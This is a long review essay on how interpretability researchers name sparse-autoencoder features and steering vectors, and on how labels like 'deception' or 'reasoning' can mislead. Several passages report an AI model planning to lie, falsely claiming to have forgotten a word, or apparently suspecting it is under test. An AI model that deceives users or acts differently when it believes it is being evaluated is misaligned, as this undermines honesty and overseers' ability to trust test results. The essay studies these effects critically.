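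Liu and Deng counted a feature as semantic if its top tokens were similar in both spelling and the model's representation, and if its scores were concentrated on a few tokens. About 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in the 9B version passed. These percentages depend heavily on the cutoffs, which they set at the median of one reference layer for each measure. The remaining features may still have a function. For example, some might affect where the model directs its attention, which a list of promoted words would not show.

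To check that the lists describe real effects, Liu and Deng switched off semantic features on the prompts that activated them most, and compared each with a non-semantic feature of matched size at the same position. Switching off the semantic feature changed the score of its top token more in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. The typical change was between 0.8 and 7.1. A change of 0.8 alters the odds of that token against an unaffected one by a factor of about 2.2. Because the test again used only the strongest examples, it doesn't show what the features do when they fire weakly.

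A feature can be given a misleading name even when the list of words it promotes is correct. One of Liu and Deng's features promotes "trusted" and "Trust", but also "distrust" and "mistrust". A reader who saw it labelled "trust" might expect the feature to make the model more trusting. The list supports only the claim that the feature makes the model more likely to use words about trust.

In the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, many features responded to a clear group of input tokens, but almost none promoted a clear group of output tokens. In late layers, the pattern was reversed. An early feature may therefore have a good label for its inputs but no simple effect on the output that a label could describe.

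In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) train a language model to label a feature from its direction alone. They add the direction to the model's activations and fine-tune the later layers to produce an explanation. The trained model can label new features without searching text for examples.

Meng and colleagues trained their labelling model on labels that other models had written from top-activating examples, and scored it by how often it agreed with such labels. In their best setup, the new labels agreed with the old ones for 52% of ordinary test features and 56% of features in a test set with stricter quality requirements. For a late layer of the smallest model, agreement was about 5%. The researchers note that agreement does not establish that a label is correct. If the old labels tend to be too broad, a model that learned the same fault would score better. The method replaces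 the search for examples, but it has not yet given independent evidence of what the features mean.

### Good scores from random networks

Andrew Maul found that questionnaires about the nonsense word "gavagai" could pass the usual reliability checks. Heap and colleagues ran a comparable control on SAEs. They replaced the learned parameters of several Pythia language models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers. If label scores measure whether an SAE has found concepts that a model learned, the scores should be much lower for these randomized models.

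The researchers randomized the models in three ways. The first version had the original random weights from before training. The second had new random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones. The third was like the second but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the start of the network. As another control, they gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token had a different input each time it appeared. They trained SAEs on all of these models, sampled 100 features from each SAE, and had Llama 3.1 70B write and score the labels.

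In Pythia 6.9B, the fuzzing scores for the trained and randomized models overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. The trained and randomized models differed more at small sizes, where the randomized versions scored relatively poorly. An earlier study of single-layer models also found a clear difference. So a model that has learned nothing can still get a high average label score, at least if it is large.

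The feature labels for a random network can be accurate. A random network still turns the word "Tuesday" into a similar activation each time, so an SAE can have a feature that fires on "Tuesday", and the label "fires on the word Tuesday" would be correct. But that label would not show that the network had learned what "Tuesday" means.

Heap and colleagues found a measure that does distinguish the models. For each feature, they calculated how widely its activation is spread over different tokens:

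H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t. A feature that fires only on "Tuesday" has an entropy H of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight words has 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if features became more abstract. In the randomized models it was mostly lower and did not rise in the same way. However, the noise control had high entropy throughout, so high entropy alone is not a sign of abstraction.

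The study covers one family of models, one collection of text and one labelling model. Heap and colleagues claim only that average label scores can't show that SAEs on trained models find learned concepts, not that the SAEs fail to find them. They recommend routinely including a randomized model as a baseline. A researcher who reports that 80% of features have good labels should also report the figure for the same network with random weights.

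### How people and models choose names

Scoring treats a label as a prediction, but someone still has to choose the words. Topic models are a useful comparison because their numerical output also has to be named. A topic model finds groups of words that tend to appear in the same documents, and a researcher names each group after its most probable words.

*Objectifying the Subjective* (Hingmire, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied how people label topics from lists of words. It showed 36 people the 25 most probable words for each of five topics and asked them for a label and their reasoning. The topics came from research papers on language processing, US Senate speeches, or posts about software design. Participants typically started from a few salient words and then adjusted their interpretation to fit the others, which psychologists call anchoring and adjustment. They saw the words in order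 of probability but not the probabilities themselves, so they could not have weighted the words exactly. The study was small and its analysis qualitative, but it gives a plausible account of how one striking word can determine a label.

Hingmire and colleagues also show how such a name can shape a conclusion. A 2008 study of research papers labelled one topic "Classical MT" (machine translation) and another "Statistical MT", and reported a paradigm shift in the field. The top words for "Classical MT" were "japanese", "method", "case", "sentence", "analysis", "english", "dictionary", "figure", "japan" and "word", with neither "machine" nor "translation" among them. If the researchers had called this topic "Japanese language analysis", its decline would have looked like a change in which language people studied. They may well have had good reasons for their label, but according to Hingmire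 and colleagues they did not explain it.

A label also depends on what the labeller knows. The same study labelled one topic "Categorial Grammar", although neither word was among the topic's top ten. One of those ten was "lambek", which a specialist would recognize as a reference to Joachim Lambek's work on categorial grammar. Most other readers would probably have chosen "logic".

A language model's priors influence the names it gives. Researchers can test for this when they know the correct names, as they did in *How Causality Bridges the Semantic Gap* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). They hid between 20% and 90% of the vari names in five questionnaires and several sets of measurements from robots and a car, then tried to restore them with various methods.

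One of the car's hidden variables was its acceleration along the road. One method, which has a language model describe the data, labelled this variable "pitch rate". That name already belonged to another variable, and the method also gave it to a second hidden one. Another method labelled the acceleration "front left wheel speed" and used the same label for three more variables. A car might well record both quantities, but the names came from what the language model had learned about cars and hardly at all from the measurements.

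Zhang and colleagues' method first estimates which variables cause which, without using any names. It then uses those causal relations and the few known names to estimate where each missing name should lie in a space of meanings, and a language model turns each position into words. The method correctly named the acceleration. With half the names hidden, it found 2.2 times as many correct names for the car's variables as the best alternative.

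The result is most convincing for the car, where an engineer can check what a sensor measures. For the unobserved factors behind a questionnaire, the "true name" is the one in the published scoring key. A method would therefore get full marks for calling Eysenck's third factor "Psychoticism" but might get none for calling it "impulsive unsocialized sensation seeking". The method also needs some correct names to start with, and its lead narrowed when 90% of them were hidden. The researchers have not yet tried it on SAE features, for which nobody has a list of true names.

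### Do labels affect the results?

One reply is that names are harmless as long as the calculations don't use them, a view Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) take in *From Benchmarks to Skills*. They analysed the scores of 60 language models on 44 benchmarks and found eight factors. They had language models propose names for the factors, then refined those names. They state that the labels are "used only for exposition" and do not affect the loadings or the models' scores. This is correct, because renaming all eight factors would not change any of the numbers.

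Some of Maimon and colleagues' explanations for their results depend on the factors' names. They compared the factors with votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two answers, and found that two factors were only weakly or unevenly related to the votes. For "Long Document Comprehension", they suggested that voters rarely submit long documents, so the site offers few chances to reward the skill. For "Precision & Fidelity", they concluded that voters favour fluency and confidence over factual precision.

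SQuALITY, which tests summaries of long documents, has by far the largest loading on "Precision & Fidelity", at 0.78. A mathematics benchmark follows at 0.49, then QuALITY, which tests question answering on long texts, at 0.41. Someone could reasonably have named this factor after long texts too. The first explanation would then have applied to it, and the weak correlation would not have reflected badly on the voters. The name "Precision & Fidelity" is also defensible, since two of the five strongest benchmarks involve mathematics. We can't tell from the loadings alone which explanation is right.

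The name "Social & Ethical Judgment" has even less support. The factor's highest loading is 0.38, for a benchmark on toxic comments, so it accounts for about 14% of the variance in that benchmark. The next highest is 0.33, for MMLU, a general knowledge exam. Maimon and colleagues nonetheless attribute the top models' scores on this factor to safety training. Someone who knew it only as "Factor 6" would be unlikely to think of that explanation.

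A check with different prompts led to the same interpretations. This shows that the labelling models are consistent, but they could all still be anchoring on the same salient benchmark.

### Free text in place of labels

A short label can't say much about an activation that combines hundreds of features. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the dictionary of features with ordinary text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor, which sees only those paragraphs, produces an estimate ĥ of the original activation. Both learn to make the estimate as close as possible. Their success is the fraction of variance explained:

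FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation, so always guessing the average gives a score of 0 and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The NLAs for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

As the researchers acknowledge, this objective does not require the text to be readable or related to the meaning of the activation. The text is readable because they first trained the verbalizer on summaries that Claude had written of the passages behind the activations, and then penalized it for drifting too far from that style. Anthropic's public announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", a less careful name for the output that the training objective does not justify.

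Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, not that it correctly describes what the activation does. A false description can still identify something. For example, "the man drinking champagne" may pick out the right guest at a party even if his glass contains sparkling water.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026), an experiment by researchers in the MATS training programme, supports this argument. The researchers trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One started from Claude's honest summaries, and the other from summaries Claude had been told to make false.

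| Starting summaries | FVE after training | Claims that fit the text |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| False | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The two versions reconstructed activations almost equally well, although one made about ten times as many accurate claims. One likely reason for the similar reconstruction is that even the false summaries usually quoted the passage's final word correctly. An NLA trained only on the paragraph about that word reached an FVE of 0.67, so the rest of the text may add little to the reconstruction. Training also lowered the honest version's accuracy, which was 21% at the start.

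This was one small model with limited training data. Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 was much more accurate, with 64% of its claims about the theme of a passage correct, though only 24% of those about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that paraphrasing the text or translating it into French barely harmed the reconstruction, so the two models were not relying on a secret code in the wording. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but not consistently enough to verify any single claim.

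The best evidence for NLAs therefore comes from other tests, in which the NLA's text gave researchers a hypothesis that could have turned out to be wrong. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet, the text mentioned a plan to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text, along with related words, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then changed its rhyme about half the time. Early versions of the model also sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the NLA's text suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had not.

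Claims about what a model believes are harder to check. In safety tests, the NLA's text often described Claude as suspecting a test, even when Claude never mentioned it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed that such descriptions were more common in tests than in ordinary use and became rarer when they made the tests more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation that only tracked how artificial a prompt looks would change in the same way. The NLA measure flagged two of 50 ordinary coding conversations, and both were about designing evaluations. Two cases are weak evidence, but an activation that represents the topic of testing would explain them at least as well as a belief about being tested would. Researchers could try to distinguish these explanations by using conversations that discuss evaluations at length but are plainly real, and tests that don't look like tests.

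## Conclusions that rested on the label of an SAE feature

A label can mislead people who use it to explain a model's behaviour, even if it scores well on the feature's strongest examples. To find out how much a conclusion depends on the label, we can follow McDermott's advice about "G0034" and replace the label with the feature's number. Suppose a study reports that a model admitted a mistake after researchers turned down its "deception" feature. The finding then becomes that the model admitted the mistake after researchers turned down feature 4812. That may be well established, but it doesn't show that the model had been lying.

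### A coffee feature that fires on coffins

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with public SAEs for each of its 32 layers, to try to reproduce the results of Templeton and colleagues. A language model had written the feature labels. One feature in layer 29 was labeled "references to coffee" and fired on "coffee shop", but also on "coffin". It apparently responds to the letters "coff" in any word.

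The researchers then turned the feature down strongly and had the model finish a sentence in which five people at a funeral lowered something. Normally the model wrote "coffin", but with the feature turned down it used other words, such as "casket". This change would be puzzling to someone who trusted the coffee label, but it follows from the feature's response to spelling, since "coffee" and "coffin" begin with the same four letters.

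Several other labels failed in similar ways.

| Label | What the feature did |
|---|---|
| "the word 'Morocco' and its variations or related concepts" | also fired on "morsel" and "morals" |
| "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" | also fired on exposure in photography |
| "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" | fired on "cup of poison" but not on "coffee" alone |
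| "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts" | fired on more than 96% of all tokens |

Layer 18 has five features with labels about coffee, including one for "coffee culture" and one for coffee's "cultural significance". Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to fit each label and measured how strongly all five features responded to them. Only two of the five sets of terms activated the intended feature more than the other four features. Readers could easily assume that the five labels refer to five distinct concepts, which would be the jangle fallacy. They could also commit the jingle fallacy by assuming that features with the same label are the same. Three features in different layers are all labeled "references to coffee", but they respond to different words and steer the model differently.

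Ronge and colleagues picked their examples by hand, so they can't estimate how many labels are wrong. Some of the features also have a consistent pattern that a less interesting label, such as "words containing 'coff'", would describe accurately.

### Features for reasoning

Reasoning is hard to separate from the words that usually accompany it. When a language model works through a problem step by step, it often writes "wait", "let's" and "therefore", so a feature that only detects those words will look like a feature for reasoning.

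Several teams had identified "reasoning features" by comparing worked solutions with other text. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features chosen this way in six open models, covering 22 combinations of model, layer and data. The worked solutions were for hard mathematics problems or general questions, and the other text came mostly from the web. The researchers ranked features by the difference in average activation between the two kinds of text, divided by the standard deviation, and kept the top 100.

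They then found the words that activated each feature most strongly and inserted a few of them into the web text. Depending on the configuration, this raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features. These figures count effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations, and the researchers classified each feature by its strongest result across several ways of inserting the words. In the 14 main configurations, 23% to 66% of the features showed a large effect of at least 0.8 standard deviations. Even by this stricter count, a few words activated many supposed reasoning features in text that contained no worked solution.

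The researchers next had another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, look for counterexamples to 248 of the features that had passed the first test. For each feature, Gemini guessed what pattern activated it, wrote text with that pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrased reasoning passages to remove the pattern. Text without reasoning counted as a false alarm if it activated the feature to more than half its maximum on the original reasoning passages. A paraphrase counted as a miss if activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or formal phrases such as "The problem asks".

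Ma and colleagues suggest a reason why SAEs might favour such phrases. Suppose an activation during reasoning has two parts. One is a cue, such as "wait", which always has the same direction and has strength a. The other is the content of the reasoning, which has a typical overall strength b and varies so much that it spreads evenly over m other directions. With a sparsity penalty of λ, the best sparse description reduces the strength of each feature by λ/2 and sets anything weaker than that to zero. The cue is a single strong feature, so it loses little. The content consists of many weak ones, so most of it disappears. Ma and colleagues prove that the expected share of the content's energy (its squared length) that remains is at most

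√(2/π) × e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√m / (2b)

If a and b are both 1 and λ is 0.4, the cue has a strength of 0.8 and keeps 64% of its energy. Content spread over 100 directions keeps at most 5.4%, and content spread over 400 keeps less than 0.01%.

The theorem assumes that the SAE has a perfect dictionary and that the content is spread evenly across the m directions. If each problem strongly used only a few of those directions, they would exceed the cutoff and remain. The theorem therefore shows how an SAE could miss reasoning but doesn't prove that real SAEs do. Ma and colleagues present it only as motivation for their experiments.

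Ma and colleagues also define a genuine reasoning feature very strictly. It must fire reliably on reasoning and much less on other text, ignore typical reasoning phrases that appear without reasoning, and respond about equally when someone rewords the same argument. A feature that responded partly to reasoning and partly to the word "wait" would fail, as would a feature that represented reasoning only in combination with others. Ma and colleagues say their results don't rule out either possibility. It would help to know how many features with simple labels, such as "coffee", would pass the same search for counterexamples.

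Without the label, the finding is that certain features are, on average, about 0.7 to 1.0 standard deviations more active on worked solutions than on web text. This difference could help detect worked solutions. It doesn't show that a model reasons more when the features are active, or that turning them up would improve its reasoning.

Ma and colleagues steered Gemma 3 12B by amplifying three of the features. Accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems was 26.7% without steering and 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% with the three features. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, it fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. The lowest score is well below the 25% expected from guessing, so the steered model probably often failed to give a usable answer. An improvement would not have shown what the features represent either, because a feature for "wait" could make a model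 write "wait" more often and check its work more without representing the checking.

### Deception features and claims of consciousness

A wrong label matters more when a study treats it as evidence about whether a model is sincere. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) told models to focus on their own act of focusing, then asked about their experience. Most of the models described some kind of experience, though they usually denied having any when given other prompts.

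The researchers tested whether such claims were roleplay by steering Llama 3.3 70B with the SAE from Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*. They chose features with labels about deception and roleplay, gave the model the same instruction to focus, and asked, "Are you subjectively conscious in this moment?" The table uses Berg and colleagues' published data for six features, with ten runs at each setting. Without steering, the model said yes in 30% of runs.

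| Label of the feature | Said yes when suppressed | Said yes when amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Characters pretending or feigning behavior | 90% | 30% |
| Maintaining deception or cover stories through careful actions | 90% | 0% |
| The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona | 100% | 10% |
| Tactical deception and misdirection methods | 70% | 10% |
| Acts of deception and dishonesty | 60% | 10% |
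| Instructions to maintain roleplay by concealing artificial nature | 100% | 0% |

In the main test, the researchers steered two to four of these features at a time, in 50 runs for each direction. The answer was yes in 96% of runs with the features suppressed and 16% with them amplified.

Berg and colleagues found that amplifying roleplay features made a model claim consciousness less often. If these claims were roleplay, they reason, amplification should have produced more of them, so the result, taken at face value, means the model may be roleplaying when it denies having experiences. They don't claim that the model is conscious, and they accept that it could be imitating human self-descriptions without representing the imitation as roleplay.

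The argument works only if the labels correctly describe how the features affect the model's answers. If they do, suppressing the features makes the model more sincere, and "yes" is its sincere answer. But a result inconsistent with a label is evidence against that label. The last feature in the table is supposedly about concealing an artificial nature. A model that hid being artificial would presumably claim to be conscious, as a person would, but amplifying this feature eliminated such claims. Answers from runs with amplified deception features include "I am a machine processing language, not experiencing", which openly states that the model is artificial.

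If the features are numbered instead of labelled, the result is that subtracting certain directions makes the model say yes more often, and adding them makes it say no. Subtracting them also leads to short answers such as "Yes. I am here. Now.", while adding them leads to longer explanations that the model is only a program. Berg and colleagues themselves describe such explanations as typical of the training that turns a language model into an assistant.

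If the features control this trained style of denial, suppressing them would remove it, and the model would give whatever answer the conversation made likely. Since the model has just been describing its own focus and presence, "yes" would be a natural continuation. We would learn that the denials depend on training, but not whether they are false.

The researchers ran three controls, which narrow the possibilities but don't settle this. The first used TruthfulQA, 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The model answered 44% truthfully with the features suppressed and 20% with them amplified. This is the best evidence for the labels because the questions have known answers. But both figures come from steered versions of the model, so amplification may have made its answers worse without suppression improving them. The test also measures whether the model repeats misconceptions,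 which is different from lying.

The second control tested whether suppressing the features makes the model more likely to produce anything its training discourages. The researchers steered the same features on prompts about violence, sex, self-harm, politics and toxic language. Suppression did not make the answers more objectionable, and toxicity was somewhat higher when the features were amplified. This is evidence against a general effect on obedience to training, but the model could still have a separate habit of denying consciousness.

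In the third control, the researchers replaced the instruction to focus with other prompts, and the model never claimed to have experiences under either kind of steering, so the effect depends on that instruction. If suppression makes the model honest, its denials after the other prompts must be honest too. The sincerity reading then holds only if the model has experiences while focusing on its own focus and at no other time.

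These controls vary the prompt or the topic but not the features. Steering random features by the same amount would show whether the effect has anything to do with deception or roleplay. The researchers could also ask a question where answering "no" would be a claim of experience, such as "Are you a machine without any awareness?" If suppression mainly makes the model agree, it would answer "yes" to this question too.

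Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models*, suggest that the features may track compliance with training rather than untruthfulness. If so, suppressing them might lead the model to believe it is sentient rather than reveal a belief it already had. In their own experiments, they asked models roughly 50 questions about sentience. They also used questions with known answers to train classifiers that detect, from a model's activations, which answer it takes to be true. To separate belief from output, they included runs in which the model had to say yes or no regardless of the truth.

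Llama 3.1 70B's average probability of answering "yes" was 0.23 for questions about itself and 0.96 for questions about humans. The most accurate type of classifier gave 0.21 and 0.98, so its results showed no sign that the denials were untruthful. However, "truth classifier" is also a label. Researchers trained the classifier on questions such as whether humans can get bruises, and it may not work for questions about consciousness. Two other types of classifier were much less reliable, and their outputs tended to match whatever answer the researchers had forced the model to give.

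Kaiser and Enderby did not use the instruction to focus, so their results don't directly contradict those of Berg and colleagues. They plan to apply their classifiers after that instruction, which would be a better comparison. The original steering experiment has become harder to repeat in the same way because Goodfire deprecated its interface in February 2026.

Later descriptions of the study often leave out that "deception" and "roleplay" are feature labels. The Decoder's article *New research finds LLMs report subjective experience most when roleplay is reduced* uses "roleplay" this way in its headline. The survey *The state of AI consciousness research* describes the finding as self-reports that strengthen "when deception is suppressed". Someone who reads only these descriptions would have little reason to ask whether the features represent deception.

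### A disclaimer feature at different doses

Researchers often check a label by steering one feature at one strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue that this test covers only one cell of a larger grid. The columns are steering strengths, from strong suppression to strong amplification. The rows are steering targets, which can be a single feature, several features together, or a random direction that changes the activations by a similar amount.

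Their main example is a feature in Qwen3 1.7B, a small open model. The text that activated the feature most strongly contained statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions", so they labelled it "AI self-disclaimer". They asked the model eight questions about its identity, 12 times each, at five doses of the feature.

| Dose | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
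| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Suppressing the feature reduces disclaimers, as the label predicts. But amplifying it makes them disappear, when the label predicts they would stay common. At +500 the model often sounds contemplative, with statements such as "I am deep in contemplation and introspection". At +1000 it repeats itself in the same style. A researcher who tried only +500 and trusted the label might conclude that the model becomes more introspective when it is more inclined to disclaim feelings.

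Much of the text at +500 is incoherent. A standard check for repeated words and very short answers found no problems, but the variety of vocabulary had fallen to 46% of its normal level, and only 12 of 96 answers were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 without steering. On Qwen, then, steering does replace the disclaimers, but mostly with a degraded version of a contemplative voice.

The researchers found a cleaner example in Gemma 2 2B, where suppressing a similar feature reduced the share of answers with disclaimers from 97% to 61% and raised the share written mainly as "we" from 6% to 100%. Vocabulary stayed almost as varied, and 89% of the answers were free of heavy repetition. Someone reading the label would correctly expect fewer disclaimers but would have no reason to expect the "we". At least 61% of the answers contained both, so writing as "we" had only partly replaced the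 disclaimers.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also suppressed the Qwen feature together with two others, labelled "philosophy-of-mind" and "wonder/cosmos". Suppressing any one of the three at −500 did not damage recipes or instructions for changing a tyre. Suppressing all three sometimes produced text laid out like a recipe but with meaningless codes in place of the details. They compared this with other changes of about the same size.

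| What they steered | Completions with meaningless codes |
|---|---|
| The three features together | 7 of 72 |
| The philosophy feature alone, at a higher dose | 1 of 90 |
| Random directions | 6 of 2,400 |
| Five other sets of three features | 0 of 360 |

The other sets of features and the random directions also damaged the text, but in different ways, so a large disturbance alone does not explain the codes. The labels would not lead a reader to expect that features for philosophy, disclaimers and wonder matter when the model writes about tomato soup. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the model needs at least some of these three to fill a text with meaningful content.

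That may be too strong, since only about one completion in ten contained the codes. The evidence that all three features are needed is also weaker than the evidence from the comparison with random directions. The philosophy feature produced one such completion on its own, and the confidence intervals for one feature and for three overlap. On Llama 3.1 8B, suppressing a single feature at a matched strength damaged the text about as much as suppressing three. Random directions caused much less damage than features in all three models.

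It is unclear how often a change of dose reveals a second behaviour. The researchers screened the 50 top-ranked features in Qwen and found no further convincing case, but the model's text was already breaking down at doses high enough to change its style.

### Labels that held up

Other labels have passed both replication and intervention. Ronge and colleagues also found a feature in layer 18 whose "coffee" label fits. It fired on coffee terms in English, German and Japanese, and fired more strongly the more closely a sentence concerned coffee. Turning it up made the model complete "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita, and turning it down stopped the model from ending a sentence about part of a Swedish breakfast with coffee. Because the results matched across languages, the feature is unlikely to be responding to a spelling pattern like "coff".

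Three more abstract labels (regret and sadness, "would have" and similar phrases, and lists) also fitted both the texts that activated the features and the effects of steering. With the sadness feature turned up, the model continued "The best thing that ever happened to me was" with a sad story. But steering worked only at suitable strengths. At low strength, a tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and tennis appeared only when the researchers doubled the strength.

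Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen had similar success with a feature in Llama 3.1 8B whose label described encyclopedic talk about AI capabilities. When they turned it down, the associated vocabulary became less common in answers to open-ended questions. Turning it up put that vocabulary into 50% to 80% of recipes and other practical instructions, and 83% of those texts were free of heavy repetition.

Some features with labels about honesty have also had the effects their labels suggest. When Templeton and colleagues amplified a feature for secrecy in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user. In another test, a user asked Claude to forget a word, and Claude falsely claimed to have forgotten it. With a feature for openness and honesty amplified, Claude admitted that it could not forget the word and revealed it. This supports the label better than a change in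 Claude's claims about consciousness would, because we know that Claude cannot delete a word from the conversation. But amplifying a feature for internal conflict had the same effect, so we can't tell from this result alone which label is right.

Researchers can also choose features by their effects from the start. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) describes prompts in which a model could reveal or withhold a secret key. The researchers counted a feature as a deception feature if steering it switched the model between the two, and they collected 112 such features. The label then refers to something the model does, but the researchers counted every answer that did not reveal the key as deceptive, so a feature that merely garbled the answer could qualify.

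A label that correctly describes what a feature detects can still be wrong about what it controls. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* examines a feature that distinguishes things a model knows about from things it doesn't, which earlier researchers had found in a Gemma model. The finding replicated on another model, where the best feature separated known from unknown items with an AUROC of 0.81. But steering that feature alone did not improve the model's decisions about when to refuse to answer, so it would be fair to label the feature "recognizes known names" but not "decides whether to answer."

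The most extensive positive evidence concerns features with very simple labels. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied features that respond to one word and its variants. Deleting such features at every layer in seven combinations of model and SAE significantly lowered the model's score for the matching word in 178 of 208 tests. This result is less surprising because they had selected features whose directions resembled the model's own representation of a word.

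Even these features did not matter equally in every SAE. In the Llama Scope family of SAEs, the word returned to near its original rank at least 96% of the time after the feature was deleted, so the model evidently did not depend on the feature. In two other families, the features were harder to replace. Cho and colleagues suspect that this is because the SAEs were trained differently. Researchers who find a feature with the same label in another SAE therefore still need to test whether the model depends on it.

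## Steering vectors named after the prompts that made them

Researchers usually name a steering vector after the one difference between its two sets of prompts that interested them. But the vector contains everything that differed between the sets, so the "afraid of marriage" vector could include some role-playing.

Suppose a researcher wants a vector for Kantian ethics. In one set of prompts, the researcher asks a model to resolve dilemmas by applying Kantian deontology, which judges an act by the rule it follows. In the other set, the researcher asks only for a decision and the reasons for it. The first set differs from the second both in requesting a theory and in specifying Kant's. If each difference shifts the activations in its own direction, the vector is the sum of the two shifts. Adding it could make the model's answers more theoretical without making them more Kantian.

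The extra content in a steering vector can even be the opposite of what its name suggests. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) built an "unsafe" vector by subtracting a model's average activation on safe exchanges from its average on severely unsafe ones. To decompose the vector, they matched each unsafe activation with the most similar safe one, trained a small SAE on the differences, and had a language model describe how each resulting direction changed the model's answers. Some of the directions concerned refusing requests, perhaps because a model trained to refuse harmful requests represents refusal when it reads one. Removing those directions from the vector changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way, which suggests that they were a real part of the vector. The names of the SAE directions also need checking, because a language model wrote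 them.

### Kantian and utilitarian vectors

Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, tested whether a Kantian steering vector is specific to Kantian ethics. In what they call a competing-target test, they compared it with a vector built in the same way for act utilitarianism, which judges an act by the welfare it produces. The usual comparison with a random vector shows only that a steering vector has some effect. A vector that made answers more theoretical in general would pass that comparison whether it was named Kantian or utilitarian.

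The study used three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3.5 9B. For each model, the researchers built 24 Kantian and 24 utilitarian vectors, one for each combination of two sources of published dilemmas, two samples from each source, two positions for the instruction (before or after the dilemma) and three methods of calculation. They also made ten random vectors as controls. They then steered the models on dilemmas they had not used to build the vectors, and another language model scored every answer from 0 to 1 for Kantian reasoning and, separately, for utilitarian reasoning.

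Write K(v) and U(v) for the Kantian and utilitarian scores of answers steered with vector v. The specificity of a pair of vectors is

½ [K(v_K) − K(v_U) + U(v_U) − U(v_K)]

It is 0 if the two vectors have the same effect on each score, and 1 if each theory scores 1 under its own vector and 0 under the other. Xu and Sun chose 1/12, or about 0.083, as the smallest useful value.

Naming a theory in the prompt gave a specificity between 0.74 and 0.98. The vectors in the main configuration gave 0.021 in Llama, 0.012 in OLMo and 0.001 in Qwen, averaged over 32 new dilemmas. On the first eight of these dilemmas, the Kantian and utilitarian vectors produced word-for-word identical answers in 5% of cases in Llama, 8% in OLMo and 31% in Qwen. This evidence does not depend on the grader, since identical answers to the same dilemma must receive identical scores. Most of Qwen's identical answers also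 matched its unsteered answers, so in those cases the vectors had no effect.

In one dilemma, a teacher suspects a student of cheating and can either follow school policy or falsify evidence. Without steering, OLMo chose to follow the policy, citing fairness and the risk of harming an innocent student. The grader gave this answer 0.83 for both theories. When the prompt asked for Kantian reasoning, the scores were 1 and 0. Both scores stayed at 0.83 under either vector. The example also shows a weakness in the scoring. An ordinary answer that names neither theory already gets most of the points for both, so a vector has little room to raise a score, although it could still lower the other theory's.

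### The shared part and the specific part

Xu and Sun explain the result by splitting the vectors into a shared part s and a specific part d:

v_K = s + d and v_U = s − d

The shared part is half the sum of the two vectors, and the specific part is half their difference. If the vectors are equally long and have a cosine similarity of c, the specific part has (1 − c)/2 of the squared length and the shared part has the rest. The average similarity was 0.85 to 0.90 depending on the model, and about 0.88 overall. At 0.88, the part that distinguishes Kant from the utilitarians has only 6% of the squared length, and the part they share has 94%.

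The shared part resembled the effect of an instruction to apply some unnamed ethical framework much more than the effect of a paragraph of filler, so prompt length alone does not explain it. Vectors for three other ethical theories also contained it, and the part common to an economic and a legal perspective was similar to it, with a cosine of about 0.7. "Apply a framework" would therefore be a more accurate name for most of either vector. Adding the shared part alone made answers somewhat more Kantian relative to utilitarian in all three models, but the effect was clearly larger than that of a random direction only in OLMo. A vector named "utilitarian" can therefore shift answers toward Kantianism.

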